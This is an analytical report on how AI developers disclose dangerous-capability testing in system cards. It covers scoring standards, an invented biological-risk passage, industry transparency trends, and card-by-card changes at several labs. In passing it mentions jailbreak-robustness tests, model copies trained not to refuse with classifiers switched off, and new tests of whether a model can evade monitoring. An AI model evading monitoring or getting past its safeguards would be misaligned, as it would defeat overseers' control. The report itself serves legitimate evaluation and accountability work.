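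Small differences in score mean little without evidence that scorers agree. If one scorer gave half a point more than another on four of 20 indicators, their totals would differ by 10 percent of the maximum. Reed and colleagues usually had two analysts score each test separately. The three researchers then discussed disagreements and took a majority vote on the few they couldn't resolve. They found some subjective judgement unavoidable and gave no figure for agreement. All three had helped to write STREAM, so their exercise doesn't show whether people who hadn't would reach the same scores.

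None of these standards is designed for models that only the developer's own staff use. Charnock and colleagues address this gap by proposing what developers should disclose about internal use. The scale from 0 to 3 could apply to those disclosures too. For instance, a figure for the gain in staff productivity would score 2 on its own, or 3 if the developer also explained how it measured the gain.

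### Scoring and rewriting a passage

Suppose a system card contains this invented passage:

> Before release we tested Model X for biological risk. It scored 61 percent on a laboratory troubleshooting test developed with outside experts, which was a modest improvement on our previous model. We concluded that Model X would not meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and we released it with our standard safeguards.

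The Foundation Model Transparency Index has an indicator for whether the developer evaluated risks before release and disclosed the results at release. This passage would help the developer earn that point if the rest of the card treated other risks similarly. It would earn nothing on a second indicator, which requires the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Reuel and colleagues designed their scale for social impacts, but it works here too. The passage scores 2 on it because it gives a concrete result but little about the method.

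The passage does much worse under STREAM. If the questions were multiple-choice, 19 indicators apply, and the passage earns 1 point in total, half for giving a score and half for stating a conclusion and the decision that followed. It doesn't describe the attacker, the questions, the model version or the prompts, and it compares the model only with its predecessor.

The developer could satisfy STREAM by writing this instead:

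> Our main concern is that a biology graduate with little laboratory experience could use Model X to fix failed experiments while trying to make a known virus. We tested this ability with all 120 questions in our test, each of which asks for every correct option from a list, with no part marks. The questions cover common laboratory methods but leave out weapons agents, so they measure only part of the danger. A typical question asks why cells died after thawing, and the correct options are slow thawing and leftover preservative. Four university virologists wrote the answers and two others checked them. Before testing, we dropped eight questions on which they disagreed, leaving these 120. We also told a government institute in advance that a score below 30 percent, the average for biology students, would rule out expert-level ability, and that a higher score would lead us to strengthen our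 safeguards. We ran the test ten times on the released model and ten times on a copy trained not to refuse and run without filters. We didn't try to break the released model's safeguards, because the copy answered everything. We tried six prompts on practice questions and chose the best: "You are an experienced virologist. Reason step by step, then list every correct option." The model could search the web and write up to 16,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, with the randomness setting at 1. We gave it no other tools and no extra training for the test. The copy averaged 61 percent (95% confidence interval 52 to 70) and scored 66 percent in its best run. We give both figures because one good answer may be enough to cause harm. Without web search, the copy averaged 55 percent. The released model averaged 9 percent because it refused 102 of the 120 questions. Fifteen virologists with doctorates,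 recruited through two European professional societies, averaged 44 percent (37 to 51). Each answered 30 questions in their own field and had up to three hours, with web access but no AI. They took about five minutes per question and could earn a bonus for high scores. We conclude that Model X can give expert-level advice on laboratory troubleshooting, and we have added stricter filters on biological questions. This test was our main evidence, and a smaller exercise with outside testers supported the same conclusion. The safety team had nine days to consider the results, and two of its seven members wanted to delay release. An outside biologist reviewed their case, and our chief executive decided against a delay. Based on earlier models, we expect better tools to add five to ten points to the score within six months. Our next model may reach our highest risk level.

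The scores change as follows.

| Standard | Original passage | Rewritten passage |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency Index: risk tests disclosed | 1 point | 1 point |
| Transparency Index: code and prompts disclosed | 0 | 0 |
| Scale of detail | 2 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 |
| STREAM | 1 out of 19 | 20 out of 20 |

The index gives both passages the same score. The rewritten version includes one prompt and one question, which aren't enough for an outsider to repeat the test. STREAM's total rises from 19 to 20 because it adds three indicators when there is a human comparison and two when there isn't.

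The rewritten passage also changes how a reader judges the model. The reader learns that 61 percent is well above the average for virologists. The model is safe on this measure only while its refusals and filters work, since it scores 9 percent with them and 61 percent without them. The developer can't easily keep its original conclusion after publishing these figures beside it. The reader can also see that two members of the safety team wanted to wait.

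Reed and colleagues give real examples of the same effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six measures of chemical and biological ability, and it did somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three measures and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

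OpenAI's o3 report shows how a test's format can hide a model's improvement. On the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent when OpenAI asked them to pick a single correct answer. When the test's designers later asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The designers published that recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have flagged the difference at the time.

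### Can a complete report describe a weak test?

STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply even if its evaluations are badly flawed. The rewritten passage would still have earned full marks if the developer had switched off web search and tried only one poor prompt, as long as it disclosed both. The score might then have been 35 percent instead of 61, and the reader would have needed to know enough about elicitation to distrust it.

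The main defence of scoring disclosure alone is that readers can't judge a test they know nothing about. Reuel and colleagues make this argument for their own scale, which records whether a developer reported an evaluation but not whether the evaluation was sound. The argument is a good one for specialists, because a specialist who reads that a team tried one prompt can object, repeat the test with a better prompt and publish the difference. It is weaker for a legislator or customer who sees only a total of 20 out of 20 and takes it as a mark for safety, which McCaslin and colleagues warn against.

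Checklists may also encourage developers to add words without adding information. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that publicising gaps could lead to superficial compliance. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking concrete questions that a developer can't answer with text that would fit any model. For example, they ask about the experience of the people who wrote the test questions and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers, rather than just whether the report describes how the test was developed.

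Two reports with equal STREAM scores may still rest on very different amounts of testing. A developer that never compared its automated marker with human experts can earn a full point by briefly explaining why, and so can one that ran no tests under alternative conditions. An explanation such as "we did not have time" could therefore earn as much as a careful study. This is consistent with STREAM's purpose, since readers learn that the work wasn't done, but a developer could reuse the same excuse from one report to the next.

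The indicators that ask for commitments are harder to satisfy with empty statements. If a developer has said it will strengthen safeguards when a model scores above 30 percent, it cannot easily explain away a score of 61 percent. It could still set the threshold so high that no model would reach it, but biologists could criticise that choice. Registering the threshold beforehand protects against later changes only if someone outside the company holds a dated copy.

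A completeness score therefore needs a separate judgement of whether the test was good enough to support the conclusion. Combining the two into one number would let a well-written account make up for a poor test. A specialist could instead report, for example, that a passage satisfies 20 of 20 indicators but that the elicitation was too weak to rule anything out. Judging the test takes more time and expertise than filling in a checklist, and specialists will disagree about it more often.

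### What should developers withhold?

Attackers can read safety reports too. A developer might help them by publishing the steps for making a weapon, little-known facts about a pathogen, or the methods that defeated the model's safeguards. Even a headline result could draw attention to a model that is useful for harm. Developers can't take back what they publish, so they have good reason to be cautious about such details.

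Publishing most of the items in STREAM poses little of this danger. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many questions a test had, how wide the confidence interval was or how many days the safety team had to consider the results. Security therefore can't explain why developers leave such details out. It better explains why they omit sample questions and details of elicitation, but Reed and colleagues note that elicitation methods can also be commercially valuable, and a public reader can't tell which reason applied.

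Developers can often publish a sample question with the dangerous details removed. Even without the pathogen's name, the question still shows the type and difficulty of the task. Some developers also keep questions private because future models might learn the answers in training, which would make the test useless. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one example carries much less of that risk than publishing the full set. An example would have been especially useful in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report, which described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning.

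McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give a trusted reader, such as a government AI institute, the details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer then prints a statement from the institute in its report, and a scorer doesn't penalise the omission. California's law already uses confidential disclosure for developers' summaries of internal risks, but it doesn't require the state to tell the public whether those summaries are convincing.

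This arrangement lets an expert examine material that the public shouldn't see, but its value depends on what the expert's statement says. "We examined the prompts and found that they followed good practice" gives readers some evidence about the quality of the test, whereas "We received the developer's prompts" shows only that the prompts exist. Reed and colleagues recommend the first kind of verification for elicitation. The expert could also say whether the withheld details weaken the developer's public conclusion, and whether the developer withheld anything for reasons other than security, such as embarrassment, since public readers can't judge this for themselves.

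## Have reports become less informative across the industry since 2023?

Several large AI developers publish less than they used to about training data, computing power, energy use and bias. It is much less clear whether they also publish less about severe risks such as biological weapons, because neither of the two main industry-wide studies measures that change. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but more because the index team scored a different set of companies than because companies stopped publishing information.

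### Three editions of the index

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. In 2023 the index team scored 10 companies using public sources it gathered itself. In 2024 it asked 19 companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Much of that year's rise came from facts that companies first made public in those reports. In 2025 the team contacted 23 companies and only 7 submitted reports, so it wrote the reports on 6 others itself.

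Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part in 2025. According to Wan and colleagues, one company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other companies, and a third said its staff were too busy.

Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress made in 2024 has reversed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the research centre that hosts the index, reports that the average score is still 4 points higher than in 2023. But 2023 was not a high starting point. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that companies were already becoming less transparent.

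Two of the 2025 scores are uncertain because the preprint of Wan and colleagues' paper, later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (2026), gives Anthropic both 46 and 43, and Meta both 31 and 28. Only 46 and 31 produce the stated average of 40.69, so those are probably correct. The 2025 edition was still the current reference in spring 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), Stanford's yearly survey of the field, the AI Index, repeated the 2025 result in its 2026 edition.

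### Comparing the same companies

In 2025 the team scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and they averaged 21.5. Five companies from the 2024 edition, which had averaged about 63, dropped out. The nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49 on average. Comparing only the same companies therefore leaves about 6 points of the 17-point fall, and the other 11 come from the change in which companies were scored.

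| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
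| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |

Seven of the nine companies scored lower in 2025, but two of them, Anthropic and Mistral, had written their own reports in 2024 and did not in 2025. In 2025, the reports that companies wrote averaged 54, and those that the team wrote averaged 25. A company can include unpublished facts, whereas the team can use only what it finds. On 59 percent of the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, no company scored a point unless it had written its own report.

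Part of the gap is probably real, since companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators of things anyone can see, such as whether a company publishes its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6 and the others averaged 3.5, a much smaller gap than in the total scores.

Without Anthropic and Mistral, the average for the remaining seven companies fell only from 56 to 54, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset most of the losses at the other five.

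The indicators also changed. Of the 100 used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered and 9 were the same. The team made several indicators stricter but also made some points easier to earn. For example, a company now earns credit if it says it lacks a figure, such as the energy its cloud provider used, and names the party that has it.

Small changes in a company's score mean little. In 2025, two members of the team scored each item separately and disagreed on 138 of 1,300, or about 11 per company, before settling the differences by discussion. Companies could then respond to their draft scores, which rose by an average of 9.7 points during that stage. The falls at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs are all smaller than 9.7 points. The falls at OpenAI, Meta and Mistral are too large to explain this way, although Mistral's may partly reflect its missing report.

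Six companies appear in all three editions, and their average score rose by about 7 points, from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had the two lowest scores in 2023, gained 41 and 27 points, while the average of the other four fell. Anthropic gained 10 points and Google gained 1. OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23, which moved them from the two highest scores of the six to the two lowest.

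Five of these six (all except AI21 Labs) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most advanced models. These five large developers averaged 38 on the index in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 38 again in 2025, by which time the test had become harder in several places.

### Facts that companies stopped publishing

Anyone can compare a company's old and new answers, regardless of its score. Wan and colleagues give examples of companies that once disclosed information and later disclosed less of it or none.

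| Company | Earlier answer | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | It trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens | None |
| AI21 Labs | Computing operations, energy use and carbon emissions from training | Its cloud providers have sustainability programmes |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power | None |
| OpenAI | How reviewers and software detect misuse, and when it warns, suspends or bans users | The model can refuse to create an image if a prompt may break the rules |
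| Meta | It used 16,000 A100 chips | The type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
| Meta | Three categories of harmful behaviour that it considered for Llama 2 | None for Llama 4 |
| Amazon | It would tell customers about new versions and give them time to switch | It does not publish its rules on versions, but labels each model's stage of life |
| Mistral | The model's weights are open | The model's weights are closed |

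Some of these losses are more serious than others. OpenAI's omission of Azure matters little, because its earlier answer is still on record. Meta's total of 7.38 million chip-hours is arguably a better guide to the scale of training than its old count of chips. Mistral disclosed that it had changed its product. Losing OpenAI's account of how it enforces its rules bears most directly on safety, because readers used it to judge whether someone misusing the model would be caught. Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4, and it stopped describing the stages of training and the instructions it gave to people who produced training data.

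Wan and colleagues present some of these cases as like-for-like comparisons on the nine unchanged indicators. But the examples cover 13 indicators, so the team had reworded at least four of them. They also give examples rather than a count, so readers can't tell how often companies withdrew facts or how often they added new ones.

Other answers became vaguer without losing points. AI21 Labs once said it had trained a model on 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another. For a later model, it said it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60 percent of them from Nvidia. Readers can still estimate the scale of the project, but less precisely.

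European law may lead developers to disclose some facts about their training data again. The AI Act requires them to publish a summary of the data they used, and Wan and colleagues expected this to raise scores from 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026) found no such summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI by March 2026, five months before the Commission could enforce the rule. They assessed five summaries from other developers, and four passed. Some of those four came from small research teams, so Blankvoort and colleagues argue that the richest companies can do the work too.

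### Reporting on social impacts

Reuel and colleagues looked further back than the index and covered far more models. They scored 186 release reports from 2018 to September 2025 on seven social impacts, each on a scale of 0 to 3. The paper gives average scores by quarter. Weighting each quarter by its number of reports gives these yearly averages.

| Year | Reports | All seven subjects | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content |
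|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The overall average halved between 2022 and 2025. Some of that fall may be due to new developers that never reported much, since the number of reports rose from 17 to 74 in two years. But Reuel and colleagues compared successive models from the same developer and found declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic. For instance, Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

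The quarterly figures are too erratic to show a recent trend. The average was 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest for more than three years, and 0.66 in the third quarter, the highest since early 2024. Only 11 reports date from the third quarter, so replacing a report that scored all zeros with one that got full marks would raise the average by 0.27. Reuel and colleagues were still searching for reports in October 2025, so they may also have missed some from the end of the period. The rise could be the start of a recovery, or it could reflect a different mix of companies.

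Environmental reporting fell the most. Reuel and colleagues say that it declined significantly after the third quarter of 2023, but their figures suggest a less steady decline. Most of the drop came between 2022 and 2023. The average then recovered to nearly 0.8 in late 2024 before falling to about 0.2 in each quarter of 2025. The index also shows low disclosure in 2025, when ten of its 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models. One of the ten, AI21 Labs, had published figures the year before.

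Outside researchers fill some of the gaps. On the same scale, their evaluations averaged 2.64, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. The comparison favors outside researchers because Reuel and colleagues found the outside evaluations by searching for papers and rankings on each subject, and a paper about bias will naturally describe its bias tests well. Outside researchers also can't supply facts that only the developer has. Only 8 percent of developers' release reports covered the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content, and outside researchers reported almost nothing about them either.

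### Why developers report less

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025 to find out why some subjects get so little attention. One interviewee at a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the political climate had led the company to play down bias. Another said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing about it because they didn't want to look bad.

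That last remark describes selective disclosure, but it is one person's account of how companies behave. Nobody compared the unpublished energy figures with the published ones, so the interviews can't show that companies withheld results that were worse than those they had reported before.

Interviewees also gave reasons that don't involve hiding anything. They said that good tests don't exist for several of the subjects, that non-profit developers lack staff, and that some cloud providers won't reveal where their data centres are, which a developer needs to know to estimate emissions. These problems could explain why a subject has always received little coverage, but they explain the fall in environmental reporting less well, because developers had reported on that subject in earlier years.

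Concern for reputation can also lead a company to report more. On average, companies reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech, and one interviewee linked this to business customers' fear of embarrassment. A company can reassure those customers by testing for toxic output, whereas disclosing its carbon emissions mostly invites criticism.

Silence about training data and computing power probably has other causes. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which give companies a reason not to say what they trained on, and to large investments in computing, which companies may see as a competitive advantage. The companies thought to have used the most computing power were among the least open about it. The fact that so many developers withhold the same kinds of information fits the theory that publishing it would harm them.

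But these costs don't affect every company equally. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosures about data, computing power and other inputs, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 on the whole index, and those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for such information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM also had less to protect. It put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, which is small by the standards of the largest developers.

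The five members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues attribute this to large companies wanting to avoid a very low ranking but gaining little from a high one. If they are right, the index may discourage these companies from disclosing nothing but give them little reason to publish difficult results.

### Longer explanations for silence

Companies' answers to the index team have become longer, but some of the added text only explains why a company won't answer. Anthropic missed 54 points in 2025, and for half of them it gave the same boilerplate statement that the information was proprietary and it was protecting its competitive position and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged not publishing the information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30.

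Google's reasons for withholding information were sometimes specific enough to dispute. It said that details of its training data could help someone corrupt that data, that figures for computing power could help competitors or attackers work out its methods, and that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact. Readers can question the last reason because other companies have published figures. The security argument is harder to assess from outside, but Google and Anthropic, which both cite security when withholding some facts, have both described how they protect their models from theft.

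An explicit refusal to disclose is still more useful than an omission. Once Google says that it keeps its computing figures private to protect trade secrets, readers know that the figures exist, which removes the doubt in Dye's model. But this doesn't push the company to publish if readers accept that it would withhold good figures for the same reason.

Length is also a poor sign of decline here because the index team asked companies to give complete answers instead of pointing to other documents, and in 2025 it supplied model answers for the first time. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the extra length to those instructions. Some of the longer answers are also better. IBM, for example, copied its scores on seven kinds of harm into its report instead of just naming the technical paper that contained them. Longer reports for the index therefore don't show that system cards have filled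 up with boilerplate.

### Less about risk than about capability

Companies still report much less about a model's risks than about its strengths. The table shows how many of the 13 companies met comparable indicators in 2025.

| What the company disclosed | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of those it considered or built in | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
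| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Most companies named risks and safeguards, but few published evidence about them. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met the indicator for testing risks before release and publishing the results at the same time as the model. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while results about risk could expose a company to lawsuits.

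A company that misses the indicator on risk tests may still have published information about risk. Google was not among the four companies that met it, although Google DeepMind published chemical and biological test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The indicator has conditions on timing and coverage, and a yes-or-no score doesn't show which one a company failed to meet.

OpenAI scored 35 overall on the index, below the average of 41, but earned 7 of the 10 points for risks and safeguards, the same as Anthropic. Writer scored 72 overall but earned only 4 of those 10 points. Google earned 3, Meta 1 and xAI none. A higher total score therefore doesn't mean that a company discloses more about risks and safeguards.

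The gap between capability and risk is also long-standing. Wan and colleagues found it in both earlier editions, but they merged and rewrote the risk indicators in 2025, so the scores can't show whether it has widened. OpenAI's total fell by 14 points in a year, and its weaker account of how it deals with misuse explains at most a small part of that drop. The rest could have come from indicators on data, computing power or customers, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

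Reuel and colleagues' results also don't settle whether reports have become less informative, because their study covers only social impacts. They read reports from bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute but left them out of the scores because those bodies test for dangers such as biological weapons. A developer that cut ten pages on bias and added thirty on biological weapons would score lower, even if its report had become more informative about the worst outcomes.

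Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. Reuel and colleagues found that its reporting on social impacts declined, yet its report on Claude Opus 4 was among the most detailed that Reed and colleagues found on chemical and biological tests. A single report can't show a trend. To find out whether reporting on severe risks has improved or declined across the industry, researchers would have to score reports from 2023 onward against the same detailed standard and include the companies that published nothing.

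## How have individual developers' system cards changed from one model to the next?

A company's successive system cards can show whether it has become less open about severe risks, which industry averages can't. OpenAI now explains some of its biological tests better than it did in 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish results that reflect badly on their models. Google spreads its reporting over several documents, and some of its cards give little detail. Across these companies, models have begun to pass tests that earlier models failed, so those tests can no longer rule out danger. Developers' most important conclusions therefore rely more on expert judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check.

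### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google still had not published one and that critics saw this as breaking promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a short model card in mid-April and told Fortune that a more complete report would come "once per model family". Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, that the next full report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. It later published that report as *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

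OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. Its reason, according to Fortune, was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was last updated on 20 August, six weeks later, but may have been first published sooner.

It is harder to tell whether Google was late again in 2026. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Google DeepMind's list of cards, *Model cards*, gives 13 October for Argon's. But the list gives only the date when Google last published or updated each card, so an earlier version may have accompanied the announcement. The list has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released that model only as an experiment.

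Under all of these explanations, the company decides which models need a report. A model that isn't the company's strongest can still be popular, and therefore widely misused. Reporting once per family has a similar weakness. One critic quoted by Fortune feared that Google would stop publishing separate results for versions it had trained further for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Since January 2026, California's law has narrowed this discretion for the largest developers.

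Meta and xAI have both published more since then. Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, but the documents Samadi compares in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* include a Safety & Preparedness Report for Meta's 2026 model, Muse Spark. In its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI commits to describing its methods and results for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

### Longer cards and changing contents

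Anthropic's system cards grew by more than 60 percent between November 2025 and May 2026, according to page counts given by bloggers. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) puts that card at 150 pages, and *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026) puts the next at 212. The card for Opus 4.7 had 232 pages, according to kingjinsight, and the one for Opus 4.8 had 244, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a LessWrong post. The earlier card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had at least 103 pages, since the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) locates the biological and chemical tests on pages 88 to 103.

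Some of this growth is new information. The Opus 4.7 card covers nine areas of risk and capability, and kingjinsight notes that Anthropic included transcripts of failures and comparisons with the previous model and a stronger internal one. OpenAI's cards have usually been shorter. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called that model's card "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is a long web page with no fixed page count.

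Companies also emphasize different subjects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed five developers' documents from 2025. It found the most extensive safety tests in OpenAI's GPT-5 card and the most detailed account of the whole system in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card. Google wrote more about training data and sustainability, and xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack.

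Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models search public documents and vote on whether each subject was detailed, mentioned or absent. xAI was among the companies that scored about 80 percent by this method, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave it no points for risks and safeguards in the same year. The two projects used different indicators and rules for what counted as disclosure, so an automated coverage score is a poor substitute for reading the cards.

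The table below summarises the main changes. One entry comes from *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a critique published by the Norwegian research institute Simula.

| Cards | Added | Kept | Vaguer or harder to check | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Three biology tests that use unpublished laboratory data, new cyber tests and new tests of whether the model can evade monitoring | Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting with expert comparisons | Thresholds for the new biology tests, which rest partly on a survey of experts | Three cyber tests and two prompt-injection tests. Two older biology tests appear for the last time |
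| Anthropic, from Opus 4 to Opus 5.5 | Many more pages, and references to separate risk reports | Conclusions about biological weapons, and results on which the model got worse | Conclusions that rely on comparison with another Claude model | Some details about contaminated training data, according to Simula |
| Google, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash | A separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro | A model card for each release | The identity of Gemini 3 Pro's outside testers | Full sections on limitations and acceptable use in the 3.7 Flash card, which refers readers to an earlier card |

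Google's reporting has improved for its flagship model but remains weak for some smaller ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in the same month as the model, without the delay of the previous spring. The framework behind it covers weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. But thezvi complained that Google didn't name the outside organisations that tested the model, so readers can't ask them to confirm Google's account.

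Google DeepMind's August 2026 card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, says that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations", which is boilerplate that would fit any language model. For more on limitations, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash. This saves repetition, but readers must work out which of the older model's limitations still apply.

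### Biological tests and human scores

OpenAI no longer relies on the single-answer format that hid o3's improvement on the virology test. For Astra, it used the method the test's designers recommend. Each of the 322 questions has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 percent, so readers can see that Astra's 55.8 percent is far above the expert average.

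OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon, which is part of what OpenAI calls High capability. It compared each result with a threshold based on experts' scores.

| Test | Questions | Experts | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
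| Errors in published laboratory methods | 108 | 19 scientists with doctorates | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 60 | Most common expert answer | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 156 | 12 scientists with doctorates | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse many dangerous questions, and marking a refusal as wrong makes it look like ignorance. The effect is largest in the third test. Astra's scores there correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, or 54 if refusals count as successes, so it apparently refused 16 questions. Excluding those questions would have given a score of 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. Astra is below the threshold if refusals count as wrong answers and above it by the other two methods. Because OpenAI published both scores, readers can see how much its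 conclusion depends on how refusals are scored.

OpenAI concluded that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds and treated it as High. These thresholds come closer to the concrete conditions that Reed and colleagues found missing from the leading 2025 reports, but they would be stronger evidence if readers knew that OpenAI had set them before seeing the scores.

Anthropic's reporting on biological and chemical risks was already detailed in 2025. The Future of Life Institute found more than ten biological and chemical evaluations in the Opus 4 card, with human and AI scores for comparison. One was a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon. The institute rated Google's coverage for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. Google DeepMind now says on its safety framework page that it gives full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in the cards,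 so a reader who looks only at a Gemini card will miss much of the evidence.

### Which version did the developer test?

A capability score is hard to interpret unless readers know whether the model was trained to refuse such questions. For its hardest biology tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual training to refuse. This version did better than the ordinary model at predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter animal cells (0.45 against 0.42), but worse at predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). Removing refusals therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score, and a developer that published results from only one version could understate the model's ability.

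OpenAI used other set-ups for other questions. To measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), it tested the model without the classifiers that protect the released product. This measured the robustness of the model itself, so a poor result would not mean that an attacker could defeat the whole system. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the model's biological abilities, received both helpful-only and ordinary versions and ran its capability tests with the classifiers switched off.

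OpenAI described elicitation in more detail in some places than in others. For the test on unpublished security flaws, it disclosed the software that ran the model, the level of reasoning effort, web access and the use of up to 64 subordinate AI agents. But at the start of its section on dangerous capabilities, it wrote only that it had tried various methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", a statement general enough to appear in any developer's card. Scaffolding is software that helps a model use tools and work in steps.

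Comparisons with older models also need care. OpenAI warns that the scores it now gives for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. It has also changed some scoring methods. For example, its new formula for ExploitBench, a cyber test, differs slightly from the one in the GPT-5.6 Sol card and raises results a little. Comparing models within one card, where possible, therefore tracks progress more accurately than combining headline scores from several cards.

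### What happens when models pass the tests?

Developers often try to show that a model isn't dangerous by giving it a task that any dangerous model should be able to do. If the model fails, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. This method works only while most harmless models also fail the task.

Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and dangerous models pass a test 95 percent of the time. At first only 10 percent of harmless models pass, so a model that fails has only about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Later models are more capable in general, and 90 percent of the harmless ones pass too, at which point researchers call the test saturated. A model that passes now has a 21 percent chance of being dangerous, close to the 20 percent readers would have assumed without the test.

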